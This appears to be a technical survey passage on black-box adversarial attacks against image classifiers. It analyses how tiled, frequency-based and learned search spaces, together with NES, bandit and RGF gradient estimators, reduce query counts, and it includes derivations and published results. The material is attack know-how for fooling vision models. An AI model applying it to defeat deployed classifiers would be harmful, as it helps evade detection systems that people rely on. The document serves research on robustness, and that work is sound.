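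Some optimizers need an orthonormal space to work as designed. SimBA (Guo et al., 2019) picks a pattern at random, adds or subtracts a fixed amount of it, and keeps the change if the true class becomes less likely. Because the patterns are orthonormal and each is used only once, the perturbation's length after T accepted steps of size s is exactly s√T, whether the patterns are pixels or waves. With the paper's step of 0.2, an ℓ2 limit of 5 allows 625 accepted steps. *DP-TRAE* (2025) replaces single pixels with blocks of neighbouring pixels in a similar attack. The formula still holds for such blocks if they don't overlap and the attacker scales each to length 1, but it would not hold for bilinear bumps.

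Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in how visible they are. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that people can easily see low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small. A smooth search space may save queries partly by allowing changes that are more noticeable than pixel noise of the same norm.

### Restricting the search to vertices

A vertex search considers only the corners of the ℓ∞ box, which reduces the search space without reducing the number of variables. With 4 × 4 tiles, z still has 9,408 entries, but each can only be +ε or −ε. If the loss were linear across the box, the best vertex would be as good as any other perturbation in the box.

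Real loss functions are curved, and the best perturbation may leave some pixels almost unchanged, which a vertex search can't do. At ε = 0.05, before clipping to valid pixel values, all of its perturbations have the same ℓ2 length, 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. Vertex search therefore suits attacks with an ℓ∞ limit but not attacks that seek the smallest perturbation.

Ughi and colleagues found that the two vertex searches they compared did best against networks without special defences, while their BOBYQA attack, which allows intermediate values, did better when ε was especially small. This fits the idea that restricting the search to vertices can make an attack less effective in some settings, but the attacks also use different optimizers.

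Tiles and vertices combine easily, since setting every tile to ±ε gives a vertex of the full pixel box. With bilinear bumps or cosine waves, the attacker needs an extra step that keeps only the sign of each pixel's change:

D(z) = ε × sign(Az).

This decoder is nonlinear, since doubling z leaves the perturbation the same and a small change in z has an effect only if it flips a pixel's sign. Comparing a vertex search over tiles with a gradient-estimating attack over smooth waves changes the shape of the patterns, the allowed values and the optimizer all at once.

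### Spaces that grow during the attack

A coarse-to-fine attack begins with a few large tiles and divides them when it stops making progress or has tried them all. Ughi and colleagues write the perturbation as a sum over levels:

perturbation = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + Aₗzₗ,

where each level has its own matrix and the attack keeps the earlier levels fixed while it searches the current one. Their BOBYQA attack begins with a grid of 2 × 2 × 3 and doubles its width each time, which gives 12, 48, 192, 768, 3,072 and then 12,288 variables. At one query per variable, a single pass through the first five levels would take 4,092 queries, and the sixth would take another 12,288. An attack with a budget of 10,000 queries would run out before finishing the sixth level. Its effective search space is therefore much smaller than the finest grid suggests, and a useful report would give the level at which each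 image succeeded.

When an attacker splits each tile into four equal ones and copies the old value to all four, the perturbation stays the same. Widening a DCT band also leaves it unchanged if the new waves' coefficients start at zero. Enlarging a bilinear grid can alter the perturbation slightly, because the new bumps can't always reproduce the old ones exactly.

The order in which an attack tries the variables also matters. BOBYQA works on small batches, starting with the parts of the image where brightness varies most between neighbouring pixels. In tests by Ughi and colleagues on small images, this order gave a higher success rate than a random one at the same number of queries. The attacker can work out the order from the original image without using any queries, but it is another design choice that an experiment has to hold fixed.

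Starting coarse isn't always best. When Guo and colleagues ran the boundary attack at fixed cutoffs, wider bands shrank the perturbation quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while narrower bands made slower but longer-lasting progress. They then started runs at four cutoffs in parallel, instead of following a schedule, and stopped the less successful half every 500 iterations until one was left. They counted the queries from all the runs in the total. Because the optimizer selects the search space during the attack, the two are less clearly separated than in the earlier examples.

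### When the space is too small

If a search space has too few variables, it may contain no successful perturbation, in which case more queries can't help. A failed black-box attack doesn't show whether this has happened, because the optimizer may have missed a solution. Guo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by running a white-box attack inside each DCT space, computing the exact gradient, taking its DCT and dropping the high-frequency part. The attack had no fixed limit and looked for a small perturbation. The lengths below come from the mean squared errors in the 2018 paper.

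| Variables | Success rate | Approximate ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56% | 4.8 |

Cutting the number of variables from 150,528 to 2,352 did not change the success rate but made the perturbations about 60% longer. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 3 would probably have failed on many images in the smaller space. A grid that works at a large ε may therefore be too coarse at a small one. The average perturbation is slightly shorter in the last row than in the row above it, probably because the average leaves out the harder images, on which the attack failed.

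The best patch size also depends on the goal of the attack. Willmott and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many images. Their untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks worked best with repeated patches of 3 × 3 × 3 or 8 × 8 × 3, depending on the optimizer. Targeted attacks generally failed with small patches and needed 20 × 20 × 3 or 32 × 32 × 3. On smaller images, targeted attacks worked best without repetition. These sizes don't carry over directly to the attacks compared here, because a universal perturbation has a harder task than a perturbation made for a single image.

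SimBA shows that the type of pattern can matter as much as the number. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, its DCT version usually needed fewer queries than the pixel version, with a median of 4,854 against 7,038. But it failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. The DCT version widened its frequency band whenever it ran out of waves, and both versions could try at most 30,000 patterns, so the failures probably came from the type of pattern rather than the number.

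A smaller space can also hurt an attack when the full space is already easy to search. In the white-box experiments of *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricting an attack to low frequencies weakened it when the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently. Such a restriction helps a query-limited attacker only if the benefit of finding good perturbations more easily outweighs the loss in their strength.

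### Learned decoders and what they require

Tiles, grids and cosine waves require only the size of the image. A learned decoder is a neural network that the attacker trains in advance, using outside data and sometimes a second classifier. This training doesn't query the target, so the query count doesn't reflect the resources it requires.

Tu and colleagues trained AutoZOOM's decoder as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. For Inception-v3, the first network reduces an image to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The decoder enlarges these values back into an image, and it is the only part the attacker keeps. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original image and its reconstruction, so the decoder learns what photographs look like but is not trained to produce patterns that mislead a classifier.

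Much of this decoder resembles the simpler ones. Between its trained layers, it enlarges the array once by copying each value into a 2 × 2 block, as tiling does, and once by bilinear interpolation. This may partly explain why the autoencoder needed only about 5% fewer queries than plain bilinear resizing on ImageNet.

Training the decoder needed no labels, but the choice of images helped the attacker somewhat. Tu and colleagues used about 9,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and the attacked images and target labels came from the same ten. An attacker who didn't know which classes were relevant would have had to train on a broader collection, which might have made the decoder less useful.

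A nonlinear decoder also makes it harder to control the size of the perturbation, since halving z doesn't generally halve D(z). AutoZOOM minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and the attack loss, adjusting the weight during the attack, and sets no hard limit on the perturbation's size.

TREMBA, the attack that Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, introduced, trains its decoder to produce adversarial perturbations directly. An encoder E turns the image into a short list of variables, and the decoder turns these into a perturbation. If G stands for the trained network that follows the encoder, the attack's complete decoder is:

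D(z) = ε × tanh(G(z)).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so every perturbation stays inside the ℓ∞ limit without clipping. A perturbation can approach a corner of the ℓ∞ box but never reach it.

The attacker trains both networks to produce perturbations that make a source classifier fail, which requires knowing that classifier's weights. The ImageNet experiments used 49,000 training images. The untargeted version also needs the images' labels. In the targeted version, the loss depends on the target class but the encoder receives only the image, so a new target requires new training. The attack on the unknown network then starts from z = E(x) and improves z with NES. *Back in Black* (2021), an independent comparison of attacks, also describes TREMBA as assuming white-box access to a source model.

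As in the earlier comparison of Square Attack with ODS-RGF, a fair baseline needs the same outside information as the method it is compared with. Huang and Zhang include such a baseline, which runs NES over pixels, starting from an adversarial perturbation made for the source model. The average query counts below are for untargeted attacks on three classifiers of handwritten digits. Failed attacks count as 50,000 queries, the full budget, but each method's average includes only enough failures to bring it up to the best method's success rate.

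| Method | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES over pixels | 4,380 | 5,428 | 1,183 |
| NES over pixels, started from the source | 2,113 | 4,691 | 818 |
| TREMBA | 1,064 | 1,359 | 470 |
| AutoZOOM with an autoencoder | 5,874 | 2,645 | 823 |

The better starting point alone reduces the query count by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. TREMBA reduces it by a further factor of 1.7 to 3.5, using the same optimizer and source network. Most of that second gain probably comes from the search space, although TREMBA also has a different starting point. AutoZOOM's decoder, trained only to reconstruct images, gives mixed results. On ConvNet1, AutoZOOM does worse than NES over pixels, but it also uses a different optimizer, so the decoder may not be the cause.

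Knowledge of a second network doesn't always lead to a better search space than cosine waves. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a set of orthonormal patterns from the gradients of surrogate networks and used them in SimBA. These patterns clearly beat single pixels and also beat patterns derived from the images themselves. Their results were very close to those of the DCT, which was sometimes slightly ahead. However, the comparison used a well-chosen number of DCT frequencies, which an attacker without a surrogate would have to guess or use queries to find.

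## Checking whether a search space helps before choosing an optimizer

A search space can help an attack by having few variables and by containing effective patterns. For attacks that estimate gradients, a single number combines both effects, and we can measure it before choosing an optimizer.

### The captured share and the break-even point

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image, which has d pixel values, and let V be a linear search space with m dimensions. The projection of g onto V is the vector in V closest to g. The captured share α is the squared length of this projection divided by the squared length of g. In full pixel space, α is 1. If α is 0, no step within V changes the loss to first order.

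Suppose the attacker picks q random directions in V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and measures the slope of the loss along each one. If the measurements are exact, the slope along direction uᵢ is uᵢ · g, and the gradient estimate is:

ĝ = Σ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ, summed over the q directions.

The squared cosine between ĝ and g shows how closely the two vectors align. Here it equals the sum of the squared slopes divided by ‖g‖². If the attacker measured all m directions, ĝ would be the whole projection and the squared cosine would be α. The directions are random, so each contributes α/m on average, and q of them give:

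expected squared cosine = αq/m.

In full pixel space, α is 1 and m is d, so the result is q/d. The ratio of the two is the gain from the search space:

gain = αd/m.

The factor d/m is the gain from having fewer variables, and α accounts for the loss from discarding part of the gradient. For this kind of optimizer, the space helps only if α exceeds m/d, which means it must align with the gradient better than a random subspace does. A random m-dimensional subspace has an α of m/d on average, so the two factors cancel and the attacker gains nothing.

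For an image with d = 150,528 and tiles of 4 × 4 pixels, m = 9,408 and the break-even share is 1/16, or 6.25%. If the tiles capture 30% of the gradient's squared length and the attacker measures 100 slopes, the expected squared cosine is 0.3 × 100 / 9,408 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.056. With 100 slopes measured over pixels, the squared cosine is 0.00066 and the cosine is 0.026. Matching the tiles' accuracy over pixels would take about 480 slopes, or 4.8 times as many, even though the tiles discard 70% of the squared length.

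The whole attack may save less than this. If it keeps measuring 100 slopes and moving a fixed ℓ2 distance per step, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine rather than its square. Tiles then reduce the number of steps by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. To get the full benefit, the attacker also has to adjust the number of slopes or the step length.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived a more general formula for independent random directions, which need not be at right angles. When every direction in V is equally likely, their result simplifies to αq/(m + q − 1). This is the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate recovers after the best rescaling. In the example it is 0.00316 instead of 0.00319, so the difference hardly matters while q is much smaller than m. The general formula also covers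 sampling that favours some directions over others, as happens with the overlapping bumps of a bilinear grid. (Cheng and colleagues write A² for the captured share and use α for a different quantity.)

Their own attacks measured 50 slopes per step and used a fixed step length. In these attacks, a 50 × 50 × 3 grid of tiles reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the network. The grid reduced the number of variables by a factor of 20 or 36, so the reduction in dimension alone would have been a poor predictor of the saving in queries.

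The formula αq/m holds only while q is at most m. Once the attacker has measured all 9,408 directions, the squared cosine stays at 0.3, while an estimate over pixels keeps improving and overtakes it after about 45,000 slopes. A small space is therefore better suited to a small query budget. The formula also assumes exact slopes, but measured slopes contain errors from the curvature of the loss and from rounding in the model's answers. These errors probably harm the estimate over pixels more, because typical slopes there are smaller, by a factor of 2.2 in the example.

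### Optimizers that benefit from fewer variables

The number of parameters that an optimizer must learn to model the loss grows with m, regardless of α. Full CMA-ES, for example, adapts a covariance matrix that describes which variables should change together. This matrix has about 44 million distinct entries for 9,408 variables, but about 173,000 for 588.

Meunier and colleagues ruled out several other methods, including Bayesian optimization, because these methods need a number of initial sampling queries proportional to the number of variables. At one query per variable, the initial sampling would use most of a 10,000-query budget with 9,408 tiles, but less than 2% of it with 147 tiles.

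Such an optimizer could benefit even from a random subspace, so αd/m may underestimate its gain. Running it on the random pixel groups described earlier would test this. If the signs within each group of 16 are random, the groups capture about 1/16 of the gradient, which is the break-even share. An optimizer that does better over these groups than over individual pixels must therefore be benefiting from having fewer variables.

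### Correlation between neighbouring gradient entries

For tiles, the projection replaces each gradient entry with the average over its tile. In the earlier example of a tile with entries 3, 1, 2 and −2, the average is 1. The projection has a squared length of 4, compared with 18 for the original entries, so the tile captures 22% of the gradient, slightly below the break-even share of 25% for 2 × 2 tiles. If the last entry were 2 instead of −2, the tile would capture 89%.

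The captured share depends on how strongly the entries within a tile agree. Let ρ be the average product of two different entries in the same tile, divided by the average squared entry. If the gradient entries average zero, this is their correlation. For tiles of k × k pixels:

α = (1 + (k² − 1)ρ) / k², and gain = 1 + (k² − 1)ρ.

Tiles therefore help a gradient estimator whenever ρ is positive. Since nearby entries are usually more alike than distant ones, ρ should fall as the tiles grow. The correlations in this table are invented to show the effect:

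| Tile width | ρ | Captured share | Break-even share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 59% | 25% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 30% | 6.25% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 11% | 1.6% | 7.3 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 6.1 |

The captured share falls with every increase in tile width, but the gain rises until the tiles are 8 pixels wide. Choosing the space with the highest captured share would always mean searching over single pixels.

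Ilyas and colleagues measured this agreement on 5,000 random ImageNet images. They averaged each image's exact gradient within k × k tiles, enlarged the result to full size, and computed its cosine similarity with the original gradient. They describe the similarity as relatively high even for large tiles, and conclude that tiling can reduce the number of variables by a factor of k² and still give an estimate that points in nearly the right direction.

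Their cosine equals √α, so the break-even value for k × k tiles is 1/k, which falls as the tiles get larger. A cosine of 0.3 would be too low for 2 × 2 tiles, which need 0.5, but would give a gain of 5.8 for 8 × 8 tiles.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. An optimizer can exploit this in any search space by carrying its gradient estimate over to the next step, as their bandit attack does. The finding therefore supports improving the optimizer but is not specific evidence for tiling.

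The tile measurement requires the exact gradient, so it needs a network whose weights are known. With a black-box target, the attacker can instead compare slopes along random directions of length 1 in V with slopes along random directions of length 1 in pixel space. The average squared slope is α‖g‖²/m in V and ‖g‖²/d in pixel space, and dividing the first by the second gives the gain, αd/m. Cheng and colleagues use the same principle to estimate the length of the gradient from 10 random slopes, and they estimate the captured share in a similar way.

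The test takes 201 queries if it measures 100 slopes in each space and queries the unmodified image once. The estimated gain then has a standard error of about 20% for a single image, and averaging over more images reduces this error. The test should also include images from partway through an attack, because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows.

### Random tiled noise with a single query

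Meunier and colleagues tested tiles without an optimizer. They divided each image into equal tiles, set each tile's perturbation to +ε or −ε at random, and checked whether this one perturbation changed the label. They repeated the test with different numbers of tiles, four values of ε (0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1) and three networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16). The same number of tiles had the highest success rate for every network and every value of ε.

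The captured share helps explain part of this result. To first order, random tiled noise raises the loss as often as it lowers it, and the typical size of the change is εk√α‖g‖. For noise drawn independently for each pixel, the typical size is ε‖g‖. The ratio of the tiled change to the per-pixel change is k√α, the square root of the gain, so 4 × 4 tiles that capture 30% of the gradient make the typical change 2.2 times as large. Changing ε scales the effect of every tile size equally, so the best number of tiles should stay the same as long as the loss is close to linear.

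This argument does not explain why the three networks agree, since the same number of tiles gives wider tiles on Inception-v3's larger images. Tile size relative to the image may therefore matter more than width in pixels, although two image sizes are not much evidence. Inception-v3 was also harder to fool with this noise. Meunier and colleagues suggest that its parallel filters of different sizes weaken the effect, but they did not test this.

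The best tile count for a single random query may not be the best for a whole attack. In full attacks with the Cauchy strategy, the better tile count depended on the network. An optimizer with thousands of queries can find useful fine detail that a single random pattern would rarely contain. The single-query test also applies only to untargeted attacks, since random noise is unlikely to produce one particular class out of 1,000.

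### When a small space contains a successful perturbation

A space with a high gain makes the gradient easier to estimate, but it may still contain no perturbation that succeeds within the limit. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that a small space does contain one under certain conditions. They consider a two-class classifier that predicts the positive class wherever a function f is above zero, and measure perturbations by their ℓ2 length.

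The margin of an image x is f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. If f is linear, this is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The fooling rate of V is the share of positive images that some perturbation in V, of length at most ε, moves across the boundary. Let a be a lower limit on √α, the length that remains when we project a gradient of length 1 onto V. (Dohmatob and colleagues call this limit α, so their α is a length and ours is a squared length.) The theorem has four conditions:

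- Between any two points in the positive region, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them.
- √α is at least a for all but a fraction δ of positive images.
- The gradient's length is at least β for all but a fraction γ of them.
- The limit ε is at most aβ/L.

Under these conditions:

fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ aε/2) − δ − γ,

where P is the proportion of positive images that have such a margin. If V is itself random, the result holds for the average fooling rate.

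The proof follows a straight line from x in the direction within V that lowers f fastest. After a distance s, f has fallen by at least sa‖∇f(x)‖ − Ls²/2, where the second term allows for curvature. If the margin is at most aε/2 and the other conditions hold, this brings f to zero before s reaches ε. Without curvature, the attack would succeed on images with margins up to aε, so the factor of 2 comes from allowing the gradient to change. A companion theorem gives an upper bound for convex f. If √α is at most ã at every positive point, no perturbation in V can fool the classifier on an image whose margin exceeds ãε.

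In the tile example, α = 0.3 gives √α = 0.55. With a limit of 5 and all the conditions met, the theorem guarantees success for margins up to about 1.4. If f is linear, the attack can reach margins up to 2.7, compared with 5 in full pixel space, so a perturbation within the tiles must be about 1.8 times as long to achieve the same result.

We can use this relationship to estimate α from the white-box attacks in Guo and colleagues' 2018 paper. Restricting those attacks to 2,352 low-frequency waves increased the average perturbation length from 2.0 to 3.2. If the loss were linear, this would imply a captured share of (2.0/3.2)², or about 39%, far above the break-even share of 1.6%. This estimate is rough because the loss is curved and the attacks could change direction, so the share at the unmodified image could be much lower.

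A random subspace can contain successful perturbations without saving queries. Another result in the paper implies that a random subspace with 9,408 of 150,528 dimensions has √α of at least 0.24 with about 99.9% probability. If the loss is close to linear, the subspace will contain successful perturbations about four times as long as those in full pixel space, but its expected gain for gradient estimation is still 1.

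Dohmatob and colleagues also describe a space that makes the average α as large as possible. It is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, which are the main directions along which gradients vary across images. The average share of the gradient it captures is the sum of the corresponding eigenvalues. Finding this space requires gradients, so a black-box attacker would have to take them from another network. The space would be a useful upper reference for tiles or cosine waves with the same number of variables.

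The paper's experiments confirm the lower bounds on simulated data and on a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights. Photograph classifiers have many classes, and if they use ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), their gradients can change abruptly. A separate theorem covers this case, assuming that the gradient is nearly constant around each image. For ImageNet networks, the theory therefore supports measuring alignment but doesn't predict how large α will be.

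### Frequency sensitivity and adversarial training

Earlier, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared directions by frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added one Fourier wave at a time to test images, always with the same ℓ2 length, and recorded the error rate for each. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images. Some single-wave perturbations raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90% with one query per image.

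These results can be consistent with the success of low-frequency attacks because "low" refers to different ranges. The published ImageNet map covers only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies, up to 31 cycles across the picture. For an image 224 pixels wide, a DCT space with a cutoff ratio of 1/4 extends to 27.5 cycles, so it covers most of the map. The map suggests that the very lowest frequencies are the least useful part of a low-frequency space, but it doesn't show whether frequencies above 31 cycles would be better or worse. In CIFAR-10 images, even the highest frequency is only 16 cycles across the picture.

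Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data, made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they restricted random noise to a narrow band at the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites Tsuzuku and Sato as well as Yin and colleagues for this contrast. A captured share measured on an ordinary network may therefore be misleading for an adversarially trained one.

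*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* compared white-box attacks that kept the same number of DCT waves from the low, middle or randomly chosen parts of the spectrum. One setting kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 waves, or 18.3%. Low frequencies worked best at every size, which suggests they contain more of the useful directions than other spaces with the same number of variables.

On NASNet, a network without adversarial training, the low-frequency attack was nevertheless weaker than an unrestricted one. But a white-box attacker can compute the exact gradient directly, so searching a smaller space saves no queries. In the example with α = 0.3, the tiles would weaken a white-box attack but make gradient estimation 4.8 times as efficient.

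The low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one against an adversarially trained network in untargeted white-box attacks with one step and targeted ones with ten. The two did about equally well in the third setting, untargeted attacks with ten steps. If the loss were linear, a restricted step could not beat an unrestricted one within the same limit, so the advantage must come from curvature, which the captured share does not measure. Adding the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which alter each image before classifying it, gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. The low-frequency attack showed none of these benefits on CIFAR-10.

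*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) extends this work to vision transformers. It filtered adversarial images from four common attacks by frequency and tested them on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. Most of the attacks' effect came from low and middle frequencies. But the images were from CIFAR-10, and the experiment did not measure how much of the gradient a low-frequency space would capture.

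*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added noise of equal strength at different frequencies to images shown to two models that process images and text. Each model lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where it detected patterns best. This suggests choosing the frequency band separately for each target, but the noise did not come from a search. Neither study measures α, so the gain from tiles or cosine waves on a transformer that classifies full-size photographs is still unknown. Comparing random slopes is one way to measure it.

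## Bandit and gradient-estimation attacks with and without tiling

NES and the bandit attack both estimate the gradient of the loss from pairs of random queries, and both can work over pixels or tiles. NES discards each estimate before the next step, while the bandit attack keeps a running estimate and corrects it after every pair of queries.

### Estimating a gradient with NES

NES works with the average loss over small random changes to the image, J(x) = E[L(x + σu)]. Here u holds an independent standard normal number for each variable, and σ sets the size of the change. The gradient of this average depends only on loss values, which the attacker can query:

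∇J(x) = E[L(x + σu) u] / σ.

Since u and −u are equally likely, Ilyas and colleagues query both. With n pairs, the estimate is:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The subtraction removes the part of the loss that both queries share. If L(x) is −4 and σ is 0.001, an unpaired query would multiply uᵢ by about −4,000 whatever the gradient g, and this noise would average out only over a very large number of queries. In a pair, the −4 cancels and leaves a value close to the slope along uᵢ, so each pair contributes about (uᵢ · g) uᵢ.

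Suppose there are two variables, the gradient is (3, 1) and the first direction is (1, −1). The slope is 3 − 1 = 2, so the pair contributes (2, −2), whose sign is right for the first variable and wrong for the second. If the next direction is (1, 1), the slope is 4 and the contribution is (4, 4). The average of the two is (3, 1), the exact gradient. With 268,203 variables and 50 pairs, the estimate is far rougher. Its expected squared cosine with the gradient is 50/268,203, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.014.

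Under ℓ∞, the attack then takes the step:

x ← clip(x + h sign(ĝ)),

where h is the step size and clipping keeps each value within ε of the original image and between 0 and 1.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES is nearly the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient. They prove that least squares is optimal for such an attacker and bound the gap between it and NES. The bound is too loose to show that NES is nearly optimal. For 100 queries, it allows a gap of 1.25‖g‖² between two quantities that both average about 0.0003‖g‖². The conclusion is still plausible, because 100 random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the two methods almost equivalent.

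### Carrying the guess forward

An attacker has some prior knowledge of the gradient. Successive gradients are similar, which Ilyas and colleagues call a time-dependent prior. Neighbouring entries within a gradient are also similar, a data-dependent prior that they exploit with tiles. In their framework, bandit optimization, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss of that action. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient, and its loss is low when v points in the same direction as the gradient.

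Each round draws a random vector u with a length of about 1 and makes two queries:

L₊ = L(x + τ(v + δu)) and L₋ = L(x + τ(v − δu)).

The constant τ scales the step away from the image, and δ sets how far the two trial guesses lie from v. Under ℓ2, the attack then updates the guess and the image:

Δ = (L₊ − L₋) u / (τδ),

v ← v + ηΔ,

x ← x + h v/‖v‖,

where η is the learning rate for the guess. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would turn v away from the gradient.)

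Under ℓ∞, each entry of v stays between −1 and 1, and the update is multiplicative:

p = (v + 1)/2,

p′ = p exp(ηΔ) / [p exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) exp(−ηΔ)],

v ← 2p′ − 1,

x ← clip(x + h sign(v)).

This is the same as adding ηΔ to a running total and setting v to the tanh of that total. The sign of the total therefore determines which way each pixel moves.

With tiling, v and u have one entry per tile, and the attacker enlarges the two trial guesses to full size before querying. The tiles are 6 × 6 pixels, which reduces the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image to about 7,500.

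To first order, v cancels in L₊ − L₋, so a round measures the same thing as one NES pair. The bandit attack's advantage comes from combining rounds. The NES baseline in this paper spends 100 queries on each ℓ∞ step and then starts a new estimate. The bandit attack moves the image after every two queries, and after 5,000 queries v combines 2,500 measurements. If the gradient stayed constant, v would have a cosine of about 0.10 with it, seven times that of an estimate from 50 pairs. But the gradient changes as the image moves, and the update gives old measurements the same weight as new ones.

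The original NES attack also carried information from one step to the next, because it used momentum. The NES baseline in *Prior Convictions* probably did not use momentum, since its listed settings include only a step size and a number of samples.

### The bandit ablation

Ilyas and colleagues compared three untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 random ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries. They tuned each attack by grid search. The first column of means covers only successful attacks, and the last column gives the mean adjusted for failures.

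| Norm | Attack | Mean queries | Failure rate | Mean on images where NES succeeded | Failure-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, pixels | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | 1,526 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, pixels | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 | 4,912 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, tiles | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 | 3,120 |

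Under ℓ∞, the failure rate falls by 17.6 percentage points. Adding the running guess accounts for 10.6 of those points (60%), and then adding the tiles accounts for the other 7.0. In relative terms, however, the tiles have the larger effect, cutting the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.9 for the running guess. Under ℓ2, the tiles have the larger effect on both measures. They account for 14.9 of the 18.9 points and cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.0, compared with 1.1 for the running guess.

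Tiling also reduces the failure-adjusted means more than the running guess does, by factors of 1.8 under ℓ∞ and 1.6 under ℓ2, compared with 1.3 and 1.1. The benefit of the running guess isn't visible in the plain means under ℓ∞, where the bandit attack over pixels appears slightly worse than NES because it also succeeds on harder images.

The full bandit attack does less well on other networks, where Ilyas and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for Inception-v3. Against VGG-16 under ℓ2, it averages 594 queries, compared with 1,244 for NES, but it fails on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. The failure-adjusted means are almost equal, at 2,212 for the bandit attack and 2,260 for NES. Under ℓ∞, the full attack is better than NES by a factor of 2.2 on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on VGG-16.

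The ablation has no result for NES with tiling, so we can't calculate the interaction between tiling and the optimizer. It adds tiling only after switching from NES to the bandit attack, so tiling's factors of 1.8 and 1.6 apply only to an optimizer that already carries its gradient estimate forward. The switch to the bandit attack adds this memory, but it also reduces the number of queries per image step from 100 to 2 under ℓ∞ and from 10 to 2 under ℓ2.

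### A gradient estimator without memory, over tiles

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues come close to filling the gap. Their baseline, the random gradient-free method (RGF), discards its estimate after each step, as NES does. It measures slopes from one side only:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)] uᵢ / σ.

All q directions share the query at x, so 50 directions take 51 queries instead of the 100 that NES would need. Cheng and colleagues ran RGF and the bandit attack over pixels and over tiles, on 1,000 images with a budget of 10,000 queries. Tiled RGF used the 50 × 50 × 3 grid mentioned earlier. The failure-adjusted means below are calculated from their published success rates and query counts.

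| Norm and network | RGF, pixels | RGF, tiles | Gain | Bandit, pixels | Bandit, tiles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, Inception-v3 | 1,509 | 992 | 1.5× | 2,201 | 1,130 | 1.9× |
| ℓ2, VGG-16 | 768 | 372 | 2.1× | 1,149 | 774 | 1.5× |
| ℓ2, ResNet-50 | 710 | 458 | 1.6× | 1,415 | 816 | 1.7× |
| ℓ∞, Inception-v3 | 2,037 | 1,285 | 1.6× | 2,742 | 1,571 | 1.7× |
| ℓ∞, VGG-16 | 1,171 | 502 | 2.3× | 1,169 | 764 | 1.5× |
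| ℓ∞, ResNet-50 | 1,044 | 623 | 1.7× | 1,621 | 978 | 1.7× |

Tiles help both the bandit attack and RGF in every test, by similar amounts. The interaction, which is the bandit attack's gain divided by RGF's, ranges from 0.7 on VGG-16 to 1.3 on Inception-v3, so neither optimizer consistently gains more. The benefit of tiles therefore doesn't depend on keeping a running guess of the gradient.

The benefit of the running guess is much less certain. With tiling, RGF has the lower adjusted mean in all six tests, mainly because it fails less often. On successful attacks alone, the bandit attack needs fewer queries in three of the six. The bandit attack's settings may also suit these tests poorly, and retuning them might improve its results. The ℓ2 limit for Inception-v3 is about 16, four times the value that Ilyas and colleagues call typical.

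Cheng and colleagues also ran NES over pixels, and their results show how much a small change to the estimator can matter. RGF's adjusted mean is lower than NES's by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, probably in large part because RGF uses about half as many queries per direction. Switching from NES to the bandit attack over pixels divides the adjusted mean by 0.8 to 1.6, where a value below 1 means the bandit attack did worse. A comparison of the bandit attack over tiles with NES over pixels would leave out RGF, a better memoryless estimator.

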